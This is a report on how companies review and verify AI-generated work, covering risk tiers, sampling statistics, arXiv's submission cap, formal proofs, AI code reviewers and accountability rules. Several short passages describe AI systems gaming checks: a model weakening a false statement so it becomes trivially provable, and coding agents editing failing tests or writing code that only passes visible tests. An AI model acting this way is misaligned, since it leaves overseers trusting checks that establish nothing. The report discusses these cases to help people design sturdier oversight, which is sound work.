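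A hypothetical example shows how much risk tiers depend on accurate sorting. Suppose 50 of a week's 1,000 changes are dangerous, and five of those 50 contain a serious fault. Reviewers who rush through all 1,000 catch half of the serious faults and miss 2.5 on average. With risk tiers, they read only the high tier and catch 80% of the serious faults in it. If the sorting wrongly puts 10% of the dangerous changes in the low tier, reviewers miss 0.9 of the 4.5 serious faults they see and another 0.5 go unread, for a total of 1.4, a clear improvement. If the sorting misplaces 40%, reviewers miss 0.6 and two go unread, for a total of 2.6, which is slightly worse than rushing through everything.

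Companies could realistically put work in the wrong tier, since most of LeadDev's respondents doubted that reviewers consistently know which changes to read closely. They may also predictably rate risky work too low. Deloitte's invented references came from formatting footnotes, a task that almost anyone would have put in the lowest tier. A company can find such mistakes only if somebody regularly reads a few items from that tier.

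### Letting low-risk changes through

The most detailed account of a company that lets code changes through without a human reviewer comes from Assembled, which sells customer-support software. In *Code review bottlenecks*, Wang (2026), the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, writes that Assembled merged only slightly more changes after it adopted coding agents. The median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours in December 2025 to over 16 hours in May 2026.

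Assembled first tried automatically approving changes that only added or edited tests. This was safe but made no noticeable difference, because there were only a handful of these changes each week. The company then built a system in which two AI agents from different developers review each change separately and a third decides whether to approve it. To qualify, a change must be under 1,000 lines, follow the established patterns in the code, and come with a good description and evidence that it works, such as a screenshot. A person must still review changes to logins, billing, permissions or the handling of passwords and keys.

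A small group of engineers tried the system first. The team that owned the rules read every change and compared its decision with the system's. It found the rules too strict. Wang argues that overly strict rules are dangerous because engineers who get rejected twice stop asking, and the company learns nothing more. After the wider launch, the team checked the approvals daily, then less often as its confidence grew. It also tracked who used the system most, partly to find people who were gaming it.

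Merged pull requests rose to 2.4 times their level before coding agents, and the system came to approve 43% of them. If both figures describe the same weeks, people approved the other 57%, or about 1.4 times as many as before. Wang attributes this to reviewers concentrating better when small routine changes no longer interrupt them. Reviewers might also have started reading less closely, but Wang gives no figures on comments or reading time that would show whether they did.

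Merges of changes over 600 lines rose to 3.5 times the old level, although the system generally didn't approve changes that long. Wang treats this as further evidence of better concentration. But agents write longer changes than people do for the same task, so some of the increase may be ordinary work that now exceeds 600 lines.

Reverts stayed at 0.8% of pull requests, but there were 2.4 times as many pull requests, so the number of reverts also grew to about 2.4 times its old level. Weekly bug reports fell by 27%, but Wang warns that the period was too short to be conclusive. Wang also doesn't compare the faults in automatically approved changes with those in changes that people approved, which would be the most useful figure. Refactoring grew to 7.5 times its old level, more than any other kind of work Wang lists. Rahman and colleagues found that reviewers' willingness to accept a change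 fell most for refactoring when AI had written the change. A refactoring that subtly changes behaviour could take months to cause trouble.

Assembled was reporting on its own tool in a post that ends with a job advertisement, so it had reason to present the results well. Gill has a stronger interest because CodeRabbit sells AI review. He told Kerner that most of CodeRabbit's low-risk changes ship without human review, but gave no figures on what happened to those changes. The two accounts show that software companies can work this way, and Assembled's suggests that doing so can shorten a review queue. They provide little evidence about faults that take longer than a few weeks to appear.

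### What a sample can show

In acceptance sampling, staff check a random sample of a batch and accept or reject the whole batch based on the result. Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories developed the method in the 1920s for manufactured parts, which were also too numerous to inspect one by one.

Take a company whose AI produces 1,000 outputs a day, of which staff can check 100. They draw 100 at random and find no faults. If a share p of all the outputs were faulty, the chance of such a clean sample would be about (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so statisticians would say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3%. There is a shortcut for samples without any faults:

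highest plausible error rate = 3 / number checked

An error rate of 3% means 30 faulty outputs a day, so a morning of checking that finds no faults can't rule out nearly 30 among the outputs that nobody read. The formula also assumes that staff spot every fault in the outputs they check. If they catch only two-thirds, as people did with unfamiliar code in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, the limit rises to about 4.5%.

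Reading every high-risk item leaves less time to sample the rest, which makes the estimate of their error rate less precise. If 50 of the 1,000 outputs are high-risk and staff have time to read 100, they can sample only 50 of the other 950. If they find no faults in that sample, it shows an error rate below about 6%, or up to 57 faulty outputs. Reading all the high-risk items is usually still worthwhile. Say 2% of outputs are faulty in both groups, and a fault costs $100,000 in the high-risk group and $100 in the other. The high-risk group then contains one fault a day on average, costing $100,000, and the other group contains 19, costing $1,900 in total. A plain random sample of 100 would include only about five of the high-risk items and would usually miss the expensive fault.

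Daily samples are more informative when a company combines them. If it checks 100 outputs a day for 20 days and finds no errors, the 2,000 checks put the error rate below 0.15%, or 1.5 faulty outputs a day at a volume of 1,000. The samples can be combined only if the work stays the same, so a new version of the AI model or a new kind of task means starting the count again.

The company must also decide how many faults to tolerate in the sample. The table shows how often a batch of 1,000 would pass.

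| Faulty outputs in the batch | Passes if the sample of 100 may contain no faults | Passes if it may contain one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100% |
| 10 | 35% | 74% |
| 30 | 4% | 18% |
| 50 | under 1% | 3% |

The strict rule stops nearly all the bad batches, but it also rejects about two-thirds of batches with an error rate of 1%, which many companies would consider good. Reading the other 900 outputs in a rejected batch would take nine days, during which 9,000 more would arrive. Unless the company can have the batch redone or do without it, staff will soon start approving rejected batches without reading the rest, making this check nominal too.

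### Where sampling fails

Sampling suits outputs that resemble one another, such as product descriptions or the coding of expense claims. Each error in them costs roughly the same, so the company can multiply the error rate by that cost and decide whether the expected loss is acceptable. An average error rate across translations and payment orders would be of little use, because their errors can differ widely in cost.

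The outputs should also be fairly independent. If a supplier changes its invoice layout overnight, the AI may misread all of that supplier's invoices the next morning, even after twenty days of clean samples. The next day's sample would probably catch the problem if the supplier sends enough invoices. Code is a poor fit for sampling because later changes build on earlier ones, so one unread fault in a shared function can spoil a hundred otherwise correct changes.

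Sampling can't protect a company from rare disasters. If one output in 10,000 would wipe a customer's data, a company that produces 1,000 outputs a day would produce one of these about every ten days. Staff who checked one output in ten would catch one about every 100 days and miss the other nine. Even to show that the rate is below one in 10,000, they would need to check about 30,000 outputs without finding one, which would take 300 days. The company has to identify in advance which outputs could do such damage, and either read all of them or remove the AI's ability to cause it.

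### Sampled checks in legal document review

Lawyers have used samples to check machine-sorted documents for more than a decade, with the approval of courts. In a US civil lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents relevant to the case, and finding them can mean searching millions of emails. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), which involved about three million emails, Judge Andrew Peck approved software that learns from lawyers' decisions on some documents and then ranks the rest. The plan included a final check in which lawyers would read 2,399 documents chosen at random from those the software had set aside as irrelevant. Three years later, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, Peck considered it settled that US courts would let a party use such software. The English High Court approved the method in 2016.

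This check should compare the number of relevant documents the software missed with the number it found. Suppose the software sets aside 900,000 documents, and 12 of a random sample of 2,400 are relevant. That 0.5% rate implies about 4,500 missed documents. The software then caught about 90% of all relevant documents if it found 40,000, but only half if it found 4,500. A company that samples its low-risk tier has the same problem, because even a tiny error rate there can mean that most of its serious faults are in work nobody reads.

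Courts accepted the method partly because reading everything wasn't reliable either. Grossman and Cormack (2011) compared software-assisted searches with human review on documents from a research competition. The assisted searches found 77% of the relevant documents on average, even though people read only about 2% of the documents. Human reviewers found 59%. The software results came from two of the strongest teams, so a typical law firm might have done less well.

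This is the best precedent for approving work on the strength of a sample. The American Bar Association's example of a lawyer who tests an AI tool on some contracts before relying on it for the rest follows the same logic. But in a lawsuit, the other side wants the missing documents, and can question the method and ask to see the sample. A company that samples its own AI output has nobody with as strong an interest in finding errors, unless it appoints someone. The law also requires a reasonable search rather than a perfect one, a standard better suited to finding emails than to checking payments.

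### Smaller changes and fewer at once

A company can reduce the amount of output sent for review or make it easier to read, instead of reviewing less of it. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 51% of reviewers said they were more likely to postpone or skip reviewing an AI-written change if it was very large and not clearly divided. When asked what rule they would add for their team, some respondents wanted such changes split into smaller stages.

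Splitting doesn't reduce the total amount of code, though, and it creates more work. Assembled's engineers divided large features into pieces, as they were supposed to, and regularly had stacks of 20 pull requests for one project, each waiting for the one below it. Boonstra's team at Google had a similar problem. Smaller pieces make it possible to review each one well, but they don't help when the queue is already too long.

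Limiting the number of unfinished items does. A basic result of queueing theory, Little's law, holds that

average time in the queue = items in the queue / items finished per day

If a team finishes ten changes a day and has 40 open, each takes four days on average. If it allows only 20 open, it still finishes ten a day, but each takes two days. Developers whose agents have reached the limit have to wait or do something else, such as reviewing. But they find out sooner that a change was wrong, and fewer agents build on code that nobody has approved. One respondent to a survey by Rahman and colleagues proposed a soft limit on how many AI-written changes a contributor may have open. Respondents asked for some control on volume in 30 of the 171 usable answers about team rules, and for a policy on when AI is acceptable in about twice as many. The survey didn't test whether these measures work.

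### Flow-by-Flow

The scheme that Naito proposes in *Flow-by-Flow* limits what enters review without anyone judging whether it is good. It begins with a score for how much work a submission will probably cause, based only on things that a computer can count. For a patent application these are the numbers of claims, pages and cited references, each divided by the median for earlier applications in the field. In its simplest form,

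score = max(1, claims) × max(1, pages) × max(1, references)

An application with twice the median number of pages, claims and references scores 8. One with ten times the median number of pages but very few claims and references scores 10, because the formula counts anything below the median as 1. Otherwise a long application could lower its score by citing little. The medians should come from a fixed period, ideally before generative AI was common. If they were updated, they would rise as AI-written applications got longer, and the score would stop flagging those applications.

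The institution also caps the hours that its reviewers spend, for example at 100 a week, and unfinished work waits. Reviewers never have to hurry, even if an application takes longer than its score predicted. Submissions that score too high, or exceed a person's allowance, can still get in if the submitter gives up some of their own time. Naito describes, for example, an office where the submitter shows identification and waits two hours, multiplied by how far the score exceeds the threshold. A fee wouldn't work as well, because one high enough to deter a rich company would exclude nearly everyone else. Naito doesn't recommend the waiting room, which would be hard on disabled people and those who live far away, and offers it only to show that an institution could require time instead of money.

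Nobody has tried the full scheme. In Naito's simulation, demand exceeds capacity a median of three years later under the scheme than with hiring and training alone. The parameters are assumptions, and the advantage disappears in most runs if submitters learn to get around the score within about six years. Naito thinks they might need only one or two. The limit on submissions per person is more robust, and it keeps the load within capacity on its own for all 30 simulated years if submissions don't become more demanding.

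The proposal is meant for institutions that accept submissions from anyone, and it excludes work that machines can verify, so much of a software company's output falls outside it. But some parts would be easier to use inside a company, which knows who its staff are and could check from its own records whether a score based on lines and files predicts review time. The company could also require something more useful than waiting. For example, a developer who wants to open a sixth change could first have to review two of a colleague's, which would add review capacity as well as slowing the queue's growth.

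### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

On October 1, 2026, the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals have reviewed them, began limiting each person to two submissions a month and three papers under consideration at once. Previously, volunteer moderators had limited unusually prolific submitters case by case. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the new rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. Monthly submissions had doubled in two years to 40,363 in September, and they generated almost 9,000 support requests that month.

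Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is a 4.4% increase in a month, compared with an average of about 3% a month over the previous two years. One month is too short to show what would have happened without the limit.

The total number of submissions is also a poor test of a limit on individuals. If 40,000 people each submit one paper, a cap of two per person affects none of them and would still allow 80,000 papers. arXiv introduced its cap because a small group of authors was taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. Better measures would be how much of that time the group still takes and how long everyone else waits. Similarly, limiting a company's heaviest users of agents would spread review time more evenly, but total volume could keep rising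 as more staff start using agents.

### Objections to limits

Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's limit ties the pace of published science to volunteers' time, when researchers with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days. Even rejected papers count towards the limit of two. Companies could make the same complaint, since they bought AI agents to go faster. Naito's answer is that an overloaded institution rations its attention anyway, through delays and careless reading, and that it is better to do so openly. This is convincing for work that needs a human reader. It is weaker for low-risk work, where Assembled got more done by removing human review than it could have by capping volume. A cap therefore makes most sense for outputs that a company isn't willing to release unread.

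People also adapt to any rule, and how they adapt depends on what the rule measures. Limits on size encourage people to split their work. Assembled's engineers soon divided their changes so that each piece could qualify for automatic approval, which Wang welcomes because small changes are cleaner. Wang also notes that lines of code rose to 2.8 times the old level, so engineers weren't just dividing the same work into smaller pieces. But two harmless pieces can add up to a dangerous change. One might add an unused function that lists every customer's address, and the next might connect it to a public page. To catch this, someone has to assess the whole project before the pieces are approved.

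Limits on number have the opposite effect of encouraging people to put more into each item. After the European Patent Office began charging more for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the protection just as broad, according to research that Naito cites. People can also use a colleague's allowance. arXiv's limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting (telescoper, 2026). Naito's score combines several counts to make such tricks harder, but an AI model can rewrite a text to fit almost any set of limits, so companies would have to keep revising the rules.

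A flat limit also treats a careful researcher with three good papers like someone who submits three bad ones. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, replies that the old system was unfair too, because a few people's poor papers could delay everyone else's by days or weeks (Gault (2026)). Code reviewers in Rahman and colleagues' survey likewise considered stricter handling fair when a submitter had left the work of explaining and testing to the reviewer, but not merely because AI had written the change.

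That suggests giving people with a good record a larger allowance, as CodeRabbit takes freedom away from engineers with a bad one. A company can do this more easily than arXiv because it can trace faults to the people who submitted them. But new staff have no record, and the record of someone whose changes nobody reads will look good until the faults surface. The allowance should therefore depend on changes that a reviewer has examined, including a few chosen at random from the low-risk tier.

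## Checking AI output by machine

Risk tiers and samples leave much of a company's AI output unread, and machines can check some of it. Under Gan's formula, a company whose output keeps growing can keep checking all of it only if machines do the checking. But the formula does not distinguish between machine checks, and passing one can mean something very different from passing another. Most of the evidence comes from software, with one well-known case from online retail.

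### What a pass establishes

Suppose a shop asks a coding agent to take 10% off orders over $100, once per customer. The shop could check the agent's code in four ways. A test runs the code on a chosen case and compares the result with the expected one. A scanner searches the code for known patterns of error, such as a password written into a file. An AI reviewer is a language model that reads the change and comments on it. A formal proof is a mathematical argument that the code has a stated property for every input the proof covers, and a small program checks each step.

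| Check | What a pass shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test | An order of $120 costs $108 | Orders that nobody tested, such as one with a gift card |
| Scanner | The code has none of the listed patterns | Any fault that isn't on the list |
| AI reviewer | The model found nothing to object to | Anything the model overlooked |
| Formal proof | No order can have a negative total | A customer can use the discount twice |

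Letting a customer use the same discount twice would be a logic bug, which Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work. Logic bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect, because the program can run normally while doing the wrong thing. Unlike a scanner, an AI reviewer can at least guess at unwritten rules. Anthropic's researchers compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest ones worked best.

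A passed test is weaker evidence that the code is correct if the same agent wrote both. Suppose an agent is told to discount orders over $100 and takes that to include orders of exactly $100. It would probably also write a test that checks for a discount on a $100 order, and its code would pass.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, formal proof was too expensive for most software. The best-known success is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has only about 8,700 lines of code. Its proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires, but experts took years to write the specification (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026, *The proof is in the spec*).

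AI has greatly reduced the work needed to prove properties of software. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe how, in a few weeks, Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse.

The team started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program generated inputs and report any that make it fail. A fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. There are more than 18 quintillion possible eight-byte inputs alone, and testing them all at a million a second would take over half a million years. The team restated each test's expected outcome as a property of the compiled program. Claude then wrote a proof of that property, and a program called Rocq checked the proof. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash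 Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that for any input under 64 MB, each of the 239 test programs exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

These proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Nobody has to read them, because if Claude makes a mistake in a proof, Rocq rejects it and Claude must try again. Kleppmann argued for this approach in *Prediction* (2025). He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and he would then prefer that code to handwritten code.

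Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory flaw in the widely used library libexpat, and prepared fixes for them. Where a proof required such a fix, the proof covers only the repaired code, so users of the old version don't have the guarantee.

The guarantee has other limits. The proofs assume a program that does one thing at a time, with a fixed memory limit, on a simplified model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor. They don't cover faults that arise when several threads run at once, when a program loads other code as it runs, or when hardware malfunctions. They also establish very little about whether a library does its job, so an image library that turned every picture upside down could pass.

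A proof that code does its job needs a precise description of the job. For the compression code in the Linux kernel, the project used the published standard for the data format, and Claude proved that the code matches it. The project also produced an interpreter for part of the Python programming language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. To compare it with the standard version of Python, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 mismatches were known edge cases. Even with a proof, testing helped check whether the formal description matched the standard version.

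### Proving the wrong thing

Tolmach and Klaus point out that a checked proof leaves two questions open. One is whether the mathematical model matches the real program. When researchers asked Claude to model Etcd, a widely used database, it returned essentially a textbook description of the method Etcd is based on. That description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the code.

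A proof can be valid but establish a different property from the one people wanted. In one example, researchers gave an AI system a deliberately false step to translate into formal mathematics: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The system added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the statement never applies, which in logic makes it provable. Training that rewards an agent for finishing proofs could encourage this, because weakening the statement is often easier than fixing the bug.

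Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells expertise in writing specifications, so they have an interest in showing that specifications are hard to write. But their examples come from other people's research, and companies do face this problem. Anthropic and Theorem largely avoided it by working on the compiled programs themselves and proving that they don't crash, a requirement almost every program should meet. A company's discount policy has no such ready-made specification.

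Someone would have to write the policy precisely, and someone else should check it. That could still save a lot of reading, since a page of rules is easier to review than 2,000 lines of code and may stay the same through many code changes. Leaving this check to AI as well would be risky. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications that a language model had written.

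### AI reviewers in use

AI reviewers need no specification and can comment on almost anything, so companies have adopted them far more widely than proofs. The companies that sell AI tools mostly publicise what the tools find. For example, Tolmach and Klaus recount a post by Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, in which Claude, given a couple of short prompts, formalised some of Anthropic's code and produced 16 pull requests with bug fixes. A count of successes can't show how many false alarms the tool raised or how many bugs remained.

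An independent study, *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), examined how developers responded to CodeRabbit's AI reviewer. Developers accepted 36.4% of its reviews, either changing the code or adding an item to the list of issues. Another 7.3% started a discussion, and developers rejected the remaining 56.3%. The share accepted has risen since the tool's release.

CodeRabbit did no better on the faults that matter most. About 43% of its reviews concerned functional defects, meaning code that does the wrong thing, and developers rejected 35.8% of these as invalid. If it takes three minutes to assess a comment, 100 comments take five hours, of which nearly three are spent on comments that developers reject. Whether that time is well spent depends on whether the other 36 comments identify serious problems, such as a fault that could cause an outage, or only minor ones, such as poor variable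 names.

Other tools seem to get a similar response. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of 54,713 comments by three coding agents, cites earlier research in which developers left 60–70% of AI comments unresolved. An unresolved comment isn't necessarily wrong, since developers also ignore good advice when they are busy and sometimes reject valid warnings. These figures cover only the comments that AI reviewers made, so they don't measure how many faults the reviewers missed.

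The largest study, *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), examined the whole review process for 1.02 million pull requests in 207 open-source projects. It covered the period from before AI review until after the arrival of agents that can look up other code and run tools. The time to a decision fell from 8.5 to 6 days per thousand lines of code in projects that adopted these agents gradually, and from 10.4 to 5.9 days in projects that adopted them rapidly. It did not change significantly in projects that had already relied heavily on simpler AI reviewers.

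Measuring review time per line can overstate the gain from AI, because agents tend to write longer changes. If a 500-line change takes two days to review, that is four days per thousand lines. If an agent uses 1,000 lines for the same job and the review still takes two days, the figure halves but the wait is the same. However, Zhong and colleagues also found fewer reviews that lasted more than two days, so some of the gain is probably real.

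The study found no improvement in quality, judged by warning signs in the review process such as missing descriptions or very large changes. At least one such sign appeared in 69–76% of pull requests reviewed only by people and in 78–94% of those that involved AI. Most of the difference came from a single sign, the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's changes. A project that turns on an AI reviewer for every change will show this sign automatically. The study therefore doesn't show whether AI review catches more or fewer faults.

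The effect on human effort depended on how people and AI worked together. When a person began the review and one of the simpler AI reviewers joined later, people wrote a median of four comments, compared with two without AI. The AI comments seem to have prompted more discussion instead of settling it. This fits Murphy-Hill's survey, in which AI review didn't seem to help people keep up.

### Amazon's product pages

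Amazon uses AI to write and improve product pages, and has too many for people to read each one. Stefan Thomke and colleagues described its quality control in *Harvard Business Review* in 2025. According to *AI Output Quality Governance*, Amazon audited the output, added guardrails to stop bad text, ran A/B tests, and used what it learned to improve the system. The share of unreliable output fell from 80% to 20%.

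An A/B test shows one version of a page to some shoppers and another version to the rest, then compares what they do. It can reveal problems that no reviewer would predict, and it uses no reviewer time. But it measures whether a page sells, not whether it is true. If the AI wrongly described a jacket as waterproof, sales might well rise, and the mistake would show up only later in returns and complaints. Amazon therefore also needs to check the facts.

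Some facts are easy for a machine to check. A program can compare a dinner plate's size, shape, colour and material with the seller's data. More complicated products used to need specially trained models or manual review. Amazon Science's *Using LLMs to improve Amazon product listings* describes how language models now correct some of these products' details. In a related system that tailors descriptions to individual shoppers, Amazon uses a second language model to flag descriptions that are too generic or leave out features the shopper cares about.

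An error rate of 20% would be unacceptable for payments but can be tolerable for product pages if later checks stop most of the bad pages. Amazon also learns quickly because many shoppers see each page. A consulting firm can't copy the most distinctive part of Amazon's approach, because it can't run an A/B test on a report written for one client. The approach would transfer better to marketing emails or help pages, which many people see and a company can easily change.

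### When two checkers miss the same fault

If one AI reviewer misses too many faults, a company can add another. How much this helps depends on how often the two miss the same ones. Suppose each misses 20% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% get past both (0.2 × 0.2). But if the second reviewer misses 80% of the faults that the first one missed, adding it only reduces the share of missed faults from 20% to 16% (0.2 × 0.8).

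Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the cases in between:

both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two checkers' mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, ρ is 0. If the miss rates are equal and both checkers always miss the same faults, ρ is 1. The table applies the formula to a first checker that misses 20%. Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlations it uses, which average 0.26 for AI models from different families and 0.36 for models from the same family.

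| Second checker | Correlation | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 20%, independent | 0 | 4% |
| Misses 20%, different family | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Misses 20%, same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Misses 10%, same family | 0.36 | 6.3% |
| Misses 20%, including 80% of what the first missed | 0.75 | 16% |

In this example, switching to a model from a different family helps less than switching to a more accurate model from the same family. Gorbett and colleagues also found little average difference between same-family and different-family pairs when they had 15 models judge true and false statements. With one way of reading the models' judgements, both models in a pair accepted a false statement 9.8% of the time when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another, the rates were 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families. Rates for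 individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a company would do better to test particular pairs on its own work than to choose them by developer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also finds that models share many mistakes when answering multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. The models studied are now old, but if the pattern has continued, today's models make fewer mistakes and share a larger proportion of them.

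Both studies used short questions with known answers. Gorbett and colleagues note that correlations may be higher when one model reviews another's work, because the reviewer sees an argument for the wrong answer as well as the answer itself. Starting the reviewer in a fresh context, with the change but not the conversation that produced it, might reduce this effect because the reviewer wouldn't inherit the first agent's assumptions. This is sensible and takes little effort, but neither study tested it, and it wouldn't remove blind spots that come from the model's training.

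Checking with a different method should help more than checking with a different model, as long as the method really is different. Gorbett and colleagues tried reading the models' internal activity instead of their answers. This reduced shared errors from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the readings were more accurate. Their mistakes were at least as correlated as those in the answers. Running the code differs more from asking a model to review it, because a test fails when the output is wrong, however convincing the code looks to a language model. Testing helps less when the same model also decides what to test.

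Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence because blind spots spread from one system to the other. They are right about the false confidence, since a manager who assumed that the two models in the example erred independently would expect 4% of faults to get through, when the true figure for two models from one family would be 9.8%. But a single reviewer would miss 20%, more than twice as many, so the second check would still be useful.

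### Whether green ticks replace reading

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that additional checks draw overloaded reviewers' attention away from the code. Supporters of automation reply that machines free people to judge what machines can't, such as whether a feature is a good idea. Some of Zhong and colleagues' observations could support either side. When an agent began the review or several agents took part, the agents usually summarised the change and a person added one short comment. One reviewer wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me." The project then merged the change.

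That reviewer had at least tried to reproduce the bug, or knew it couldn't be reproduced, and said so. Other short comments may follow a careful reading that the agent's summary made quicker. In many projects, agents also started the review more often on routine maintenance, which needs less discussion. So the short comments don't show that people stopped reading, but they give little sign that people used the time saved to think harder about design.

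The reply is strongest when a check settles a question completely. Suppose a reviewer spends ten minutes of a 48-minute review looking for ways to crash the program. A proof that rules out crashes makes those ten minutes unnecessary, so the reviewer can do 12 reviews a day instead of ten without being any less careful. If an AI reviewer finds no crashes, the human reviewer still can't skip those ten minutes, because the AI may have missed one. If both results appear as the same green tick, reviewers will probably treat them alike. A company could replace the ticks with a short statement of what each check did and didn't cover, for example that no order can have a negative total but nobody has checked who qualifies for the discount.

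Companies also decide how to use the time that automated checks save reviewers. If managers respond to faster reviews by sending them more changes, reviewers won't have time for the judgements that the checks were supposed to free them to make.

### Keeping the checker honest

An automated checker can get worse without anyone noticing, so somebody has to check it too. False alarms are easier to measure than missed flaws. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) tracks the share of Claude's security findings that outside firms confirm as real. Confirmed findings aren't always useful, because they include duplicates and flaws that maintainers decide not to fix. The share also doesn't account for flaws that Claude missed.

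A company can estimate how many faults an AI reviewer misses by planting faults in changes before the review. If it secretly plants 50 and the reviewer catches 40, the catch rate is about 80%, with a plausible range from 67% to 89%. If the reviewer also found 80 real faults in the same period, there were probably about 100, and it missed about 20. This works only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones. A changed plus sign is easy to plant, but it doesn't test whether the reviewer can spot a misunderstood discount policy. Past faults that reached customers are better ones to plant. The company also has to keep a list of the planted faults and remove them all before release.

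People can also re-check a random sample of what the machine approved to estimate how many faults it missed. Say an AI reviewer checks 1,000 changes, correctly flags 42 as faulty and approves 900. If people re-check 100 of the approved changes and find two faulty, that suggests 18 faulty changes among the 900, which would mean the AI caught 42 of 60, or 70%. But if people find only two-thirds of the faults, as in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, the estimate rises to about 27 missed faults and the catch rate falls to about 61%.

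Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that doesn't need answers supplied by people. They give a model both a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models do this on the same six out of 100 pairs, they share an error on at least those six. The method can't detect models that are consistently wrong, so a low score may only mean that the models have learned not to contradict themselves.

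To track escaped errors, a company traces each fault that reaches customers back to the change that caused it and records which checks that change passed. This is slow, but it reveals kinds of fault that the company didn't think to plant.

The agents that write the code shouldn't be able to change the checks. An agent that can edit a failing test may change the test instead of the code, and one that sees every test in advance may write code that works only for those cases. A company can hide some tests from the agent and run them only at the end. It should also repeat its planted-fault audit whenever it changes the model that writes the code or the one that reviews it, because either change can alter which faults go undetected.

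## Assigning ownership and requiring understanding

A company that uses machine checks still has to choose who judges whether they are good enough and who answers for the faults they miss. It could be the person who prompted the AI, the person who approved the output, or a manager in charge of the whole stream of work. The choice matters most when the person blamed couldn't have prevented the fault.

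### Three rules and one billing error

| Rule | Who answers | What they must know | What they must be able to stop | What they must be able to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producer ownership | The person who prompted the AI | What the output does and why | Its submission | The instructions and the output |
| Approver ownership | The reviewer, sometimes a senior one | What the output does and how it could fail | Its approval, without being penalised | The output, by sending it back |
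| Batch or system ownership | A named manager | The error rate, the cost of errors and what the checks miss | The agents and the release | Limits, checks and staffing |

Suppose a phone company sells a basic plan for $20 a month and a full plan for $50. A customer who upgrades halfway through the month should pay $25 for the rest of the month on the full plan, minus a $10 credit for the unused half of the basic plan, or $15 in total. A developer asks an agent to rewrite this part of the billing code, and the agent leaves out the credit. The agent's tests pass because they cover only upgrades on the first of the month, when no credit is due. A colleague approves the change. Over the next three weeks, 4,000 customers upgrade and pay an average of $10 too much, or $40,000 in total, before anyone realizes the complaints have the same cause.

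Under producer ownership, the developer answers for the error as if they had typed the code. The developer knows why the change exists and could have found the error in a few minutes by working out one mid-month bill by hand. But a developer running ten agents at once may not have looked, and a product manager who prompted the agent might not be able to read the code. And if the developer left the credit out of the instructions because they had forgotten about it, their check will probably leave it out too.

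Approver ownership holds the colleague who approved the change responsible for the fault. An experienced billing engineer would know about the credit, but the fault is a missing line, and the review screen shows the lines that changed. The engineer would have to think of the credit unprompted, which is unlikely near the end of a long queue. An inquiry would then probably end in the responsibility vacuum that Romanchuk and Bondar describe. The rule also gives the developer less reason to check the change, since somebody else will take the blame.

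The person who produces AI output is often also the one who approves it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that 40.1% of agent-written pull requests on GitHub were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent, compared with an equivalent figure of 21.5% for human-written ones.

Under system ownership, a manager answers for the billing changes as a whole, including how often they go wrong and how much harm one can do. The manager doesn't need to know about the missing credit, only that some changes will be faulty. If the company had released the new code to 1% of customers for the first three weeks, it would have overcharged about 40 people by $400 in total. An alarm on the average upgrade bill, which jumped from about $15 to $25, might have caught the error on the first day even with a full release. Romanchuk and Bondar point to high-frequency trading, where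 computers trade too fast for people to oversee each decision. After failures in such trading, regulators introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far.

The AI-related incident at Amazon shows another fault that a system owner is best placed to fix. According to Amazon, the AI tool inferred its bad advice from an outdated internal wiki. Someone needs to be responsible for the documents the tool uses, so that it doesn't mislead the next engineer. Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance.

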